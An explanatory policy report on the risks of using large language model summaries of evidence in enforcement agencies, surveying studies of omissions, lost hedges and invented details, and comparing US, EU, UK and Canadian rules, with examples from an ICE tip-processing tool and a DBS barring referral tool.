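Missing information was the most common complaint in San Diego, with 46 comments, compared with five about invented or wrong information. One summary left out that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although a note given to the model mentioned it. The counts include only what physicians noticed and wrote down, so the true number of omissions is probably higher.

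More systematic reviews also find many errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) found omissions in 47% of 100 summaries by GPT-4 and hallucinations in 42%, though the average error had little potential for harm. Lin and colleagues tested a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 hospital stays. Their software picked out up to ten sentences per stay that the summary seemed to have missed, and two doctors judged each one. At least one of the doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. Requiring only one doctor's confirmation may overcount omissions, since doctors disagree about what belongs in a summary. But the doctors reviewed at most ten candidates from this software per stay, so they could also have missed some.

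Some omissions result from brevity. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital and found the AI versions more concise than the physicians' and about as correct, but less complete. Twenty of the AI summaries scored two or less out of five for completeness, and half of those did not describe how the patient's illness had developed.

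### How doubt turns into fact

Ms Hale's "may have" is a hedge, a word or phrase that signals doubt. Hedges are easy to lose because removing them shortens a sentence without changing what it is about. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. They tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.4-nano, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. Averaged over the tasks, the models changed how certain the sentence sounded in 30% to 49% of cases. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase the certainty as to reduce it. In one example, a radiologist gave lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and Qwen3 presented it as the cause.

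Repeated paraphrasing can increase the effect. Claude 4.5 Haiku made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five rounds. This matters for a long case file, where a model may summarise its own summaries before an official pastes the result into a briefing. Belem and colleagues used another AI model to score certainty. Its scores matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did, but the raters often disagreed with one another.

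Summaries may be especially likely to drop the hedges people use in ordinary speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese health videos, found that compressing the transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones survived more often. If the same is true of witness statements, a summary is more likely to omit a neighbour's "I dunno, could've been her" than a solicitor's "it is possible that".

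A model can also leave out who made a claim, so that "she said he did it" becomes "he did it". *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that hears second-hand that Alice has been promoted, stores the promotion as a fact and later gives her access she never had. Ordinary factuality checks pass text like this because the claim appears in the source. Kwon found the problem mainly in conversational hearsay and rarely in business email, which is a concern for agencies whose files consist largely of complaints.

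Omitting doubt from a summary affects later decisions. In experiments in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), AI agents acted on a bare assertion about 85% of the time and on a genuinely hedged remark less than 25% of the time. If an agency passes summaries from one model to another, a witness's guess could become a finding without any person deciding to believe it.

Models can also turn one event into a general pattern. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers. The models often turned a result about the people in one study into a claim about people in general, or changed it from the past tense to the present. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, and Claude models did it least. Telling the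 models to avoid inaccuracies usually made them do it more. In Ms Hale's case, this would be like changing "she shouted at him" to "she shouts at residents".

### Who did what, and when

Witnesses write "I" and "you", which a summary has to replace with names. Each time, the model may attribute a statement to the wrong person or merge two people. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 medical consultations through three commercial "scribes", tools that write a doctor's notes from a conversation. In one consultation, a scribe recorded that the patient's mother had had cancer, when it was the patient's grandmother. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (2026) found attribution errors in eight of 20 psychiatric notes that a model had rewritten for patients. A similar error in Ms Hale's file could merge her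 with the agency worker.

Models also record plans as completed actions. The scribes recorded tests as complete when the doctor had only arranged them, and listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as fitted. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026) reports the same error with drugs that a doctor had only considered or prepared. Two of its 31 summaries also put events in the wrong order.

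The order of events can decide an enforcement case. If Mr Field hit a care worker and she then seized his arm to protect herself, a summary that reverses the order makes her look like the attacker.

Translation requires further choices. A Spanish-speaking witness might write "dijo que la empujó", which can mean "she said he pushed her" or "he said she pushed her", because Spanish often leaves out the subject. English requires one, so the model has to supply it from the context or guess. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models could affect criminal cases in England and Wales, also lists dialect, idiom and offensive language as risks. For instance, a translation tool may soften an insult when the exact words are evidence of the offence.

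### Emphasis and tone

A summary can include both sides and still favour one. Complaints are often long and full of vivid detail, while a denial may take one line. If a model shortens both in proportion, the allegation might get five sentences and the denial only half a sentence.

The order of the documents may also affect the summary, and a file usually opens with the complaint. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier research in which models favoured the beginning of their input or neglected the middle. In one experiment, summaries of tweets favoured whichever dialect group came first. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Nearly 30% of the summaries left out at least one speaker's turn entirely, most often one from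 the middle. About 21% presented a speaker's claim as fact.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found almost no effect of position when Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models summarised sets of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. But the test measured how many words a summary shared with a reference text, and that score would hardly change if the summary left out one sentence about a rota.

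In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama models changed the framing of interviews and product reviews in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and the small Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. The models tended to play down praise in the reviews. In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), Pastorino and Moosavi found that news summaries from 27 models often contained more framing than summaries written by people, with especially high rates of framing on scientific and public health topics.

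A summary can weaken or strengthen the emotional tone of the evidence. Calder and colleagues warn that a model may understate a victim's distress, but in the study of psychiatric notes the model added emotional language to seven of the 20.

The study closest in subject matter to Ms Hale's case is Rickman (2025), *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, which used social care records from London. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's needs and made a copy of each, changing only the person's sex. Four models then summarised both versions. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in the words or themes it used. Google's Gemma described men's problems more directly. Its summaries used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest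 infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of the otherwise identical record for a woman referred to "subsequent health complications".

Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. Across all four models and 54 medical terms there were only 18 invented diagnoses, so the gap between summaries about men and women came mainly from leaving out details about women. An official who reads one summary at a time couldn't notice this gap, because it appears only when someone compares summaries of matched records. It could affect how serious an injury to a woman seems in a safeguarding referral.

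### Statements with no source

When Hertfordshire police tested a tool that drafts witness statements from interviews, one draft described a woman as having "average height and brown hair", although, according to Calder and colleagues, nobody had described her in the interview. In a case about mistaken identity, that description could harm an innocent person or, if the defence found the error, discredit an honest witness.

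Models often fill a gap with something plausible. In the study of scribes, one patient's name was inaudible on the recording, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. An enforcement template with a box for the date of the incident may lead a model to supply a date that no witness gave.

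Other unsupported statements are inferences. In summarising the doctors' phone calls, a model named a brain condition that neither doctor had mentioned, inferring it from a patient's confusion and history of liver disease. The study of psychiatric notes found speculation in 19 of the 20. In Ms Hale's file, a model might write that she bruised Mr Field's arm, although the deputy manager never said what caused the bruise. The inference may be right, but the official is responsible for making it.

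### Why omissions are the hardest errors to see

An omission is hard for an official to notice because the summary contains no sentence for her to doubt and check against its source. The summary without the rota is fluent and appears complete. It mentions that Ms Hale says she was not at work, so it seems to cover the subject. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court cases, describes summaries of this kind as "directionally correct, materially incomplete".

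Software also has trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges, which are models that check a text against its source for errors. The researchers took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies by removing a fact or by adding or altering one. They then tested whether the judge scored the flawed copy lower than the accurate one, which would happen half the time by guessing. Eight versions of the judge were right 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Even the best version did little better than chance when the fact was removed from one place but remained in another, much as Ms Hale's denial remains without the rota.

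The researchers' explanation is that a question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. Judges did better when they listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the summary.

People may not have this particular weakness. The same paper cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either. An official who reads a summary without the file is in a worse position, because she can find an omission only if she already suspects what should be there.

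### Wrongful action and wrongful closure

Calder and colleagues point out that an omission or an addition can make a case look stronger or weaker than it is. Ms Hale's file shows the danger of wrongful action, but a model can just as easily make a serious allegation sound minor. Suppose she had been on duty and had wrenched Mr Field's arm. If the summary described "concerns about manual handling", triage staff might close the referral as a training matter.

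The medical studies report similar errors. In San Diego, a summary described a patient's severe heart valve disease as "moderate". One of the scribes recorded that a patient had no swelling or redness when the examination had found both. In another case, the doctor had said a symptom needed urgent attention, but the scribe put it in the instructions for a routine appointment.

A summary that sounds more certain than its source can favour the person under investigation. If a care worker writes "I think I locked the medicine cupboard" and the summary states that she locked it, the official may stop asking how a resident got hold of the tablets. An agency therefore can't assume that a model's tendency to overstate certainty will always lead to too many bans.

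A single error can also cause both kinds of harm. The summary without the rota could end Ms Hale's career and let the person who hurt Mr Field keep working. The agency is more likely to hear about the harm to Ms Hale, because she can appeal. Mr Field may never learn that the authority investigated the wrong person.

### How common errors are, and whether newer models make fewer

In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The figure fell to 24.8% when they excluded invented dates and patient identities, which a real patient record might have prevented. AI models did most of the checking, and clinicians who reviewed samples upheld 32 of 33 findings.

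When the researchers rechecked a sample of the notes, between 28% and 97% had a verified failure, depending on what counted as a failure. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) says that studies of medical summaries have reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A supplier's claim that its tool is "98% accurate" therefore means little unless the supplier explains what it counted as an error.

People make these errors too. When Fox and colleagues used AI models to check 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), which used simulated family practice records, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They rated the AI version higher in 25 of 70 cases. But the comparison depends on the type of error.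 Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of containing broad generalisations were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for expert summaries of the same medical articles.

In the best-known trial at a regulator, Amazon Web Services tested Llama 2 70B in early 2024 for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which oversees companies and financial services. According to ACS's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, the model and human staff summarised public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Riotact (2024) reported that the human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the model's scored 35. Assessors did not know which summaries came from the model. According to interest.co.nz, they complained that its summaries missed nuance and added analysis that was not in the document. The scores are no guide to current models. In its report, ASIC stressed that the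 trial tested one model at one point in time, with prompts written for one task.

Newer models can read much more text at once, which has largely removed one cause of omissions. The record on other errors is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to generalise more than older ones, although every Claude model they tested had a low rate. Belem and colleagues still found inflated certainty in 2026, in a group that included several small, cheap models. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may well make fewer errors. But a later release date doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Of the two main models Rickman tested, both released in 2024, Llama 3 treated men and women alike, while Gemma showed larger differences between them than the 2019 models in the same test.

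## Deciding whether AI may summarise the evidence

An agency cannot decide whether to use AI summaries from published error rates alone, because the same mistake can be harmless in one task and ruin someone in another. It has to judge a particular use, defined by the stage of the procedure, the kind of case, and who will read the summary and what they will do with it. "Summarising complaints" is too broad to approve or refuse, but an agency could test "giving triage staff a paragraph on each complaint about a taxi driver before they read the complaint itself".

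### The stage

At triage, agencies can use AI summaries more safely to move complaints up the queue than to close them. If a summary makes a weak complaint look serious, an investigator will open the file and soon find the mistake, but if it makes a serious complaint look weak and an official closes the case, probably nobody will read the file again.

Suppose a licensing authority receives 10,000 complaints a year, 200 of which describe a real danger to passengers, and AI summaries omit the decisive fact in 5% of those 200. Staff may then wrongly close ten dangerous cases a year. If the authority checked a random sample of 100 complaints, it would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of the ten.

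Summaries are less risky during an investigation. The investigator has met the witnesses and works with the file for weeks, so she is likely to notice when a summary gets something wrong. If she uses it only to find material in a 3,000-page file, most errors will just slow her down. The risk is greater when she pastes the summary into the paper for the deciding official, who may not know that a model wrote it. An omission in that paper carries over into the decision unless the affected person spots it in the notice.

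Representations need the most caution, because courts may expect officials to apply their own minds to them, and a model may omit the very point the investigators overlooked.

### The kind of case and the cost of a missed fact

Some files are poor candidates for AI summary at any stage, because the result depends on whom to believe, who was present or the exact words somebody used, or because the evidence includes photographs, handwriting and several languages. Most of this applies to Ms Hale's file, the care worker's case with the staff rota. An official could also read all five of its documents in about ten minutes, so a summary would save very little time, and an error in it could end her career.

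A better candidate for AI summary would be 400 similar complaints about one firm's delivery charges, where the agency mainly wants to know what customers are complaining about. Even then, one may come from an employee who explains that the overcharging was deliberate.

An agency can judge the possible harm by asking how serious it would be, whether anyone could undo it, and who would notice. A fine that an appeal body can refund is less serious than a ban that stops someone working for a year. A wrongly closed safeguarding referral may be worse than either, because it leaves someone in danger.

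The agency should compare the tool with what its staff do now, because tired people skimming a backlog also miss things. If a report of abuse would otherwise wait three weeks for a reader, a summary that gets it read today may prevent more harm than its errors cause. This is a good argument for a tool that changes the order in which staff read complaints, but a much weaker one for a tool that replaces the reading.

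### Whether a simpler aid would serve

An index lists every document in the file with its date, author and type. In Ms Hale's case it would include a line such as "staff rota, 4 March, photograph", and an official who saw that line would probably open the document. Software can get an index entry wrong, but an agency can check that the number of entries matches the number of documents. The agency has no equally simple check that a summary covers every important fact.

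Search works well when the official knows what she is looking for, such as every mention of a bank account, but badly for facts she does not expect. Copied extracts would keep the daughter's "I think it was Ms Hale" as a guess, but they could still omit the rota. An agency may also be able to make the file shorter to begin with, by using a better form or the page limits that Etherington recommended.

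Aids such as an index or a search box save less time than a summary, because an official can't learn from them what 400 emails show as a whole. But if they save most of the time the agency hoped to gain, it has little reason to accept the extra risk of having a model rewrite the evidence. Using these aids may also bring lighter legal duties, at least in the European Union.

### The American test: a "principal basis"

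*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, sets out when US federal agencies' own AI needs safeguards. It covers independent regulators and AI used in enforcement, but not national security systems. It defines AI as "high-impact" if an agency uses the output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on people's rights or safety.

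The phrase "a principal basis" implies that a decision may have more than one. The memorandum also says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an official's signature is not enough to take a summary outside the rules. But a footnote adds that AI may be part of a sensitive decision process without its output being a principal basis for the result. The memorandum does not explain how much an official must rely on an output for it to count as a principal basis, which leaves an agency considerable room to argue that its summary only assists the official.

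For high-impact AI, an agency must do the following:

- test the tool before use, in a way that reflects real conditions
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not develop the tool review it, and have a named person accept the risk in writing
- monitor the tool for harm and for changes in performance
- train the people who use it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
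- give affected people timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal
- let users and the public comment on the tool, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were doing this, and had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, and can waive individual requirements in writing. The memorandum gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

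Uses on a set list are presumed to be high-impact. They include law-enforcement risk assessments of individuals, the enforcement of trade sanctions, and decisions on penalties related to government benefits. Summarising evidence is not itself on the list. To rebut the presumption, an official must document why the tool does not meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The agency does not have to give this explanation if it decides that a use was never on the list.

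According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Biden administration's memorandum had already used this test, defining "rights-impacting" AI by the same phrase, "a principal basis".

### The immigration tip line

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), invites the public to report suspected offences online. Since 2 May 2025, ICE has used a tool bought from the software company Palantir to process these tips with commercial large language models. The department's inventory of AI systems describes the tool in an entry titled *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, which an independent website reproduced in March 2026.

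The model adds a short summary to each tip, which ICE calls a BLUF, for "bottom line up front". It also recommends a case category, which it must choose from a fixed list used by ICE's investigators. The summary is always in English. If the tip is in another language, the analyst can press a button to translate its full description of the violation. DHS expects the tool to help staff find and act on urgent tips faster, and to give analysts the gist of a tip "before they review its details". DHS classifies the tool as "not high-impact", and the entry includes no reasons.

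There is a reasonable case for this classification. According to DHS, the analyst reads the summary before the tip, so the summary doesn't replace any evidence. The model cannot invent a category. A tip is also an unproven claim, often from a stranger. Investigators need to find out whether it is true before they can properly act on it, and any arrest or deportation would then be based on what they find. The tool does not score people or identify suspects, which are uses on the memorandum's list. If every tool that sorts incoming mail counted as high-impact, agencies would spend much of their testing effort on trivial systems.

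The case against starts from the word "actions". Opening an investigation is an action, and it can significantly affect the person officers then visit, even if they find nothing. Suppose two tips describe similar conduct, the model marks only one as urgent, and staff have time for only one. The recommended category is then the main reason officers went to that address. The other tip stays in the queue, so nobody may notice that a decision was made about it. The memorandum itself warns that AI can create risk even when it only informs a decision, and even when no decision is apparent.

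In its account of the benefits, DHS expects staff to act faster on tips that the model has recommended for urgent categories, so the recommendation affects whom they deal with first. This doesn't prove that the recommendation changes who eventually faces enforcement, because the order would hardly matter if analysts read every tip within a day.

The classification is weakest for tips that are not in English. The memorandum presumes that AI translation is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for an agency's action and supports "an interaction that directly informs" that action. An analyst who reads no Spanish has only the model's summary of a Spanish tip and, if she requests it, a machine translation. If the tip leaves open who pushed whom, the English version she reads may specify it anyway. DHS could reply that an online tip is not an "interaction", or that it informs an investigation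 only indirectly. Those arguments may be right, but an agency that relies on them should have to put them in writing.

DHS did write down its reasons for another Palantir tool. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes software that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants to help officers find people. DHS presumed that this tool was high-impact, then determined that it was not, reasoning that the output consists only of addresses in a standard format, that officers check them, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. The last two reasons could also apply to the tip tool, but the first could not, because summarising a tip involves choosing what matters in it, and recommending a category involves judging it.

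On balance, the "not high-impact" classification is defensible for tips in English if analysts actually read each one in full and reach the less urgent ones soon. Without written reasons, it is hard to defend for tips in other languages. Usage records could settle much of the argument by showing how often analysts open the full tip, press the translation button and change the recommended category, and how long tips in non-urgent categories wait. The inventory entry gives none of these figures.

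This case is part of a wider dispute about how DHS classifies its AI tools. Of its active AI uses in January 2026, 51 were high-impact, 108 were not, and 46 were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS argued that the tool only supports a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the principal-basis test "a pretty high definitional bar". Critics in Just Security had objected to similar reasoning in an earlier inventory, arguing that an output may still contribute to an investigation after a person has reviewed it, and that people tend to defer to machines.

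DHS revised the inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) does not mention the tip tool among the changes. It reports that DHS removed the high-impact label from one border identity tool without explanation and deleted what it had published about the tool's safeguards. DHS also removed its entry for a tool that summarised airport passengers' concerns, again without giving a reason. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, pointed out that the inventory gives less information about a system as soon as DHS decides that it is less risky. This is a weakness in the American approach, because the public loses information about a tool just when it most needs to know why the safeguards do not apply.

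The inventory may also be incomplete. According to Lawfare, records that campaigners obtained through a lawsuit show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

### The European Union's list

An annex to the EU AI Act lists the purposes that make a system "high-risk" in eight areas, including law enforcement, migration, employment and essential public services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this list is exhaustive. They also explain that human involvement doesn't change whether a purpose is on the list, so an agency can't avoid it by having a person approve the output.

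Many enforcement agencies fall outside the high-risk rules anyway, because their work isn't on the list. "Law enforcement" in the Act concerns criminal offences. Recital 59, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The same applies to systems specifically intended for financial intelligence units' administrative work under the anti-money-laundering rules. A recital guides interpretation and is not binding in itself, but a tax office could reasonably rely on this one when it uses a model to summarise a penalty case.

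The results are uneven. An AI tool that an EU country used to summarise asylum interviews would probably fall within the annex, which includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications. So would a tool that assesses whether someone should lose a welfare benefit. No entry covers fines on mortgage brokers or bans on financial advisers as such, although a ban may do more damage than the loss of a small benefit. The annex also lists tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. A tool that only summarises the same evidence neutrally may not be covered, unless someone asks it to point out which witness contradicts himself.

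A tool with a listed purpose is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence the decision and meets one other condition. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from past decision patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The supplier itself judges whether the tool qualifies. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people, which means evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour by automated means.

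Suppliers of summary tools will probably rely on the preparatory condition. Recital 53 gives indexing, searching and linking data as examples of preparation, and requires the possible impact on the later assessment to be very low. In the European Commission's view, software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by evaluating them or labels some "less useful". A tool that recommends a result or evaluates the individual case is not preparatory either.

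On that reading, it is doubtful that a tool that writes summaries of the evidence qualifies for the exemption. A model that selects which facts to include is in effect sorting them into more and less useful. The supplier could argue that the tool puts the file in order and leaves the assessment to the official, but an official cannot assess a fact they never see. The exemption would be even harder to claim if the tool also recommended a category, as the American tip tool does. An agency also can't secure the exemption by splitting the tool into modules that look harmless separately, because the Commission would assess a combined system as a whole.

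An agency that buys a general chatbot should also check whether it has taken on the supplier's duties under the Act. This may happen if it takes a system that was not high-risk and uses it for one of the listed purposes. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even if adopted.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in use before the rules apply get extra time unless their design changes significantly. The draft guidelines, which predate the final regulation, give public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply.

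### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The right belongs to individuals, so it protects the broker but not his company.

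The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, made it less certain that having an official read a summary and sign a ban takes the decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, arguing that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

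The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, since SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

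It is uncertain how far the judgment reaches. A recommended category at triage resembles a score, and if staff accept it in 99% of cases, a lawyer could argue that they draw strongly on it. A summary without a recommendation is less like the score in the Court's case, which predicted a person's behaviour, because it leaves the official with something to weigh. The gap that worried the Court is also narrower when one agency runs the tool and takes the decision, because the affected person can put all their questions to the same body. The judgment still gives an agency good reason to record how often its officials depart from the software's suggestions.

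### Britain's rule on meaningful human involvement

British law had almost the same Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. A decision now counts as solely automated if the agency takes it with "no meaningful human involvement". Such decisions were generally banned, with exceptions, if they had a legal or similarly significant effect. Most are now lawful if the agency tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, which are common in safeguarding files.

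The Act does not define "meaningful" involvement, beyond a direction to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Section 80 also sets a different test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated if nobody has an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence" it. Since Parliament used different words for other bodies, "meaningful" presumably requires more than a chance to click "reject". An official who had only an AI summary, and could not have found out that the rota existed, had that chance but lacked the information she needed to use it.

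What counts as meaningful involvement is not yet settled in law. Ministers can make regulations that define it for particular cases, and they could make the standard looser or stricter. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that on 31 March 2026 the data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance.

The classification may change little in practice for someone facing a ban, since other law will usually let him make representations and appeal. It could matter more at triage, because if an agency closes a case based on a summary, the complainant may have no other right to ask for a person to review it. She would still have to show that the closure affected her significantly.

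### Canada's wider net

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued for federal departments in 2019 and has since amended, defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". A tool that summarises evidence for an official is meant to assist her judgement, so it isn't exempt from the directive just because she signs the decision.

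A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to the harm it could cause. The effects of a decision range from minor, brief and reversible at level one to very serious and possibly permanent at level four. Higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review, training and approval, and at levels three and four a person has to make the final decision.

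The directive suits summaries better than the American or European tests because it makes departments consider early on what might happen to the person affected, and it doesn't exempt tools that only support a decision. But it does not bind provinces or cities. Departments also assess their own systems, so one that thinks of its summary tool as office software may never fill in the questionnaire.

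### Risk factors for any enforcement tool

An agency can meet its legal duties and still choose badly. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, offers a broader checklist in ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), also called Recommendation 2024-5. It names the synthesis of very large records as a task where such tools may be particularly useful. Paragraph 1 asks agencies to consider whether, and how far, a tool would:

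- make enforcement more efficient, accurate and consistent
- create or worsen unlawful or harmful bias
- produce an output that decision-makers can understand and explain
- hand decisions to an automated system
- harm people's rights, privacy, safety or opportunities, or their access to public services
- misuse or reveal trade secrets and other confidential business information
- change how the public sees the agency and its fairness.

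Summaries satisfy only half of the third factor, because anyone can understand a summary but the official who relies on it usually can't explain why the model left something out. On the first factor, consistency can count against a tool as well as for it, because a consistent tool repeats its mistakes.

In the risk assessment under paragraph 2, the agency should consider how far it can adapt the tool to its own needs and to each use, and how prone the tool is to unexpected results, including biased or harmful ones. It should ask how the developers trained and tested the tool, what quality checks exist for the data, and how much the tool depends on that data being complete and true. It should also consider what oversight is available to the agency and to the public. For a summary, checking that the data is complete includes checking whether the software can read everything in the file, including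 photographs.

The recommendation sets no thresholds, so an agency could consider all twelve factors, find serious problems under several of them and still go ahead. The list is useful only if somebody records the findings and has the authority to refuse the use of AI.

### A short decision procedure

1. Describe the use in one sentence: the stage, the kind of case, who reads the summary, and what that person will do next.
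2. Write down the worst result of one missing fact, and who would notice it. If nobody would, do not let staff close a case on the summary alone.
3. Try an index, search and copied extracts on some finished cases. If they save most of the time, stop there.
4. Check which legal rules apply, and do not assume that a person's signature takes the tool outside them. Write down the reasons for any exemption and, unless a law prevents it, publish them.
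5. Work through the factors in Recommendation 2024-5, and have someone who did not propose the tool review the answers.
6. If an official could act without reading the underlying evidence, apply the safeguards for high-impact AI even where the law does not require them.
7. Refuse the use, or approve a limited trial in which staff still read the files. Name the person who accepts the risk, and state which results would end the trial.
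8. Decide again whenever the model, the kind of case or the use of the summary changes. A tool that the agency approved for putting complaints in order needs a new decision before anyone uses it to close them.

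## Designing a summary that can be checked against the file

After an agency approves a use of AI summaries, someone has to decide what each summary will contain and how an official can trace a sentence in it to the evidence. These choices largely determine which errors the official can find. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a British public body whose decisions can end a career, has published a description of the tool it uses.

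### The barring referral tool

DBS keeps two lists of people it has barred, one for work with children and one for work with vulnerable adults. According to DBS guidance, it is illegal for a barred person to seek such work or for an employer to knowingly hire them for it. Almost 110,000 people are on the lists, and DBS added 6,431 in the year to March 2026, according to the *Disclosure and Barring Service Annual Report and Accounts* (2026).

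Many cases start with a referral from an employer. Employers have a legal duty to report someone they have removed from such work after harm, or a risk of harm, to a child or vulnerable adult. The file may contain witness statements, minutes of disciplinary hearings, social services records and sometimes video. DBS can require some organisations to hand over information, but it has no power to investigate, so it depends on documents that other people wrote.

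A typical case can pass through five stages. DBS first asks whether the case falls within its powers, and then decides whether the harmful conduct probably happened. It may next assess the risk of future harm. If it is "minded to bar", it sends the person its findings and the material behind them, and gives them eight weeks to make representations before it makes a final decision. At each stage it closes the case if it sees too little reason to go on.

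DBS published its account of the tool in mid-October 2026, in the register where British government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Illingworth (2026) explains in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the tool processes the evidence in every referral made through the online portal and produces a PDF of key information, with each point cited to the document it came from. The PDF is automatically attached when a triage caseworker first opens the case. DBS receives over 83% of its referrals online, so most files now get a summary. DBS states that caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision themselves.

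Three models do the work, all on Amazon's Bedrock service:

- GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, writes the text.
- Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B writes captions for images.
- Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 handles the search.

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that software can find passages whose numbers are close to those of a question. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) uses Titan in an assistant called Redbox. According to DBT, Redbox relies on retrieval-augmented generation, which means the writing model works from passages that a search has selected. The barring tool presumably works similarly, since DBS refers to checking answers against a "retrieval context". None of the three models is used to transcribe sound or video.

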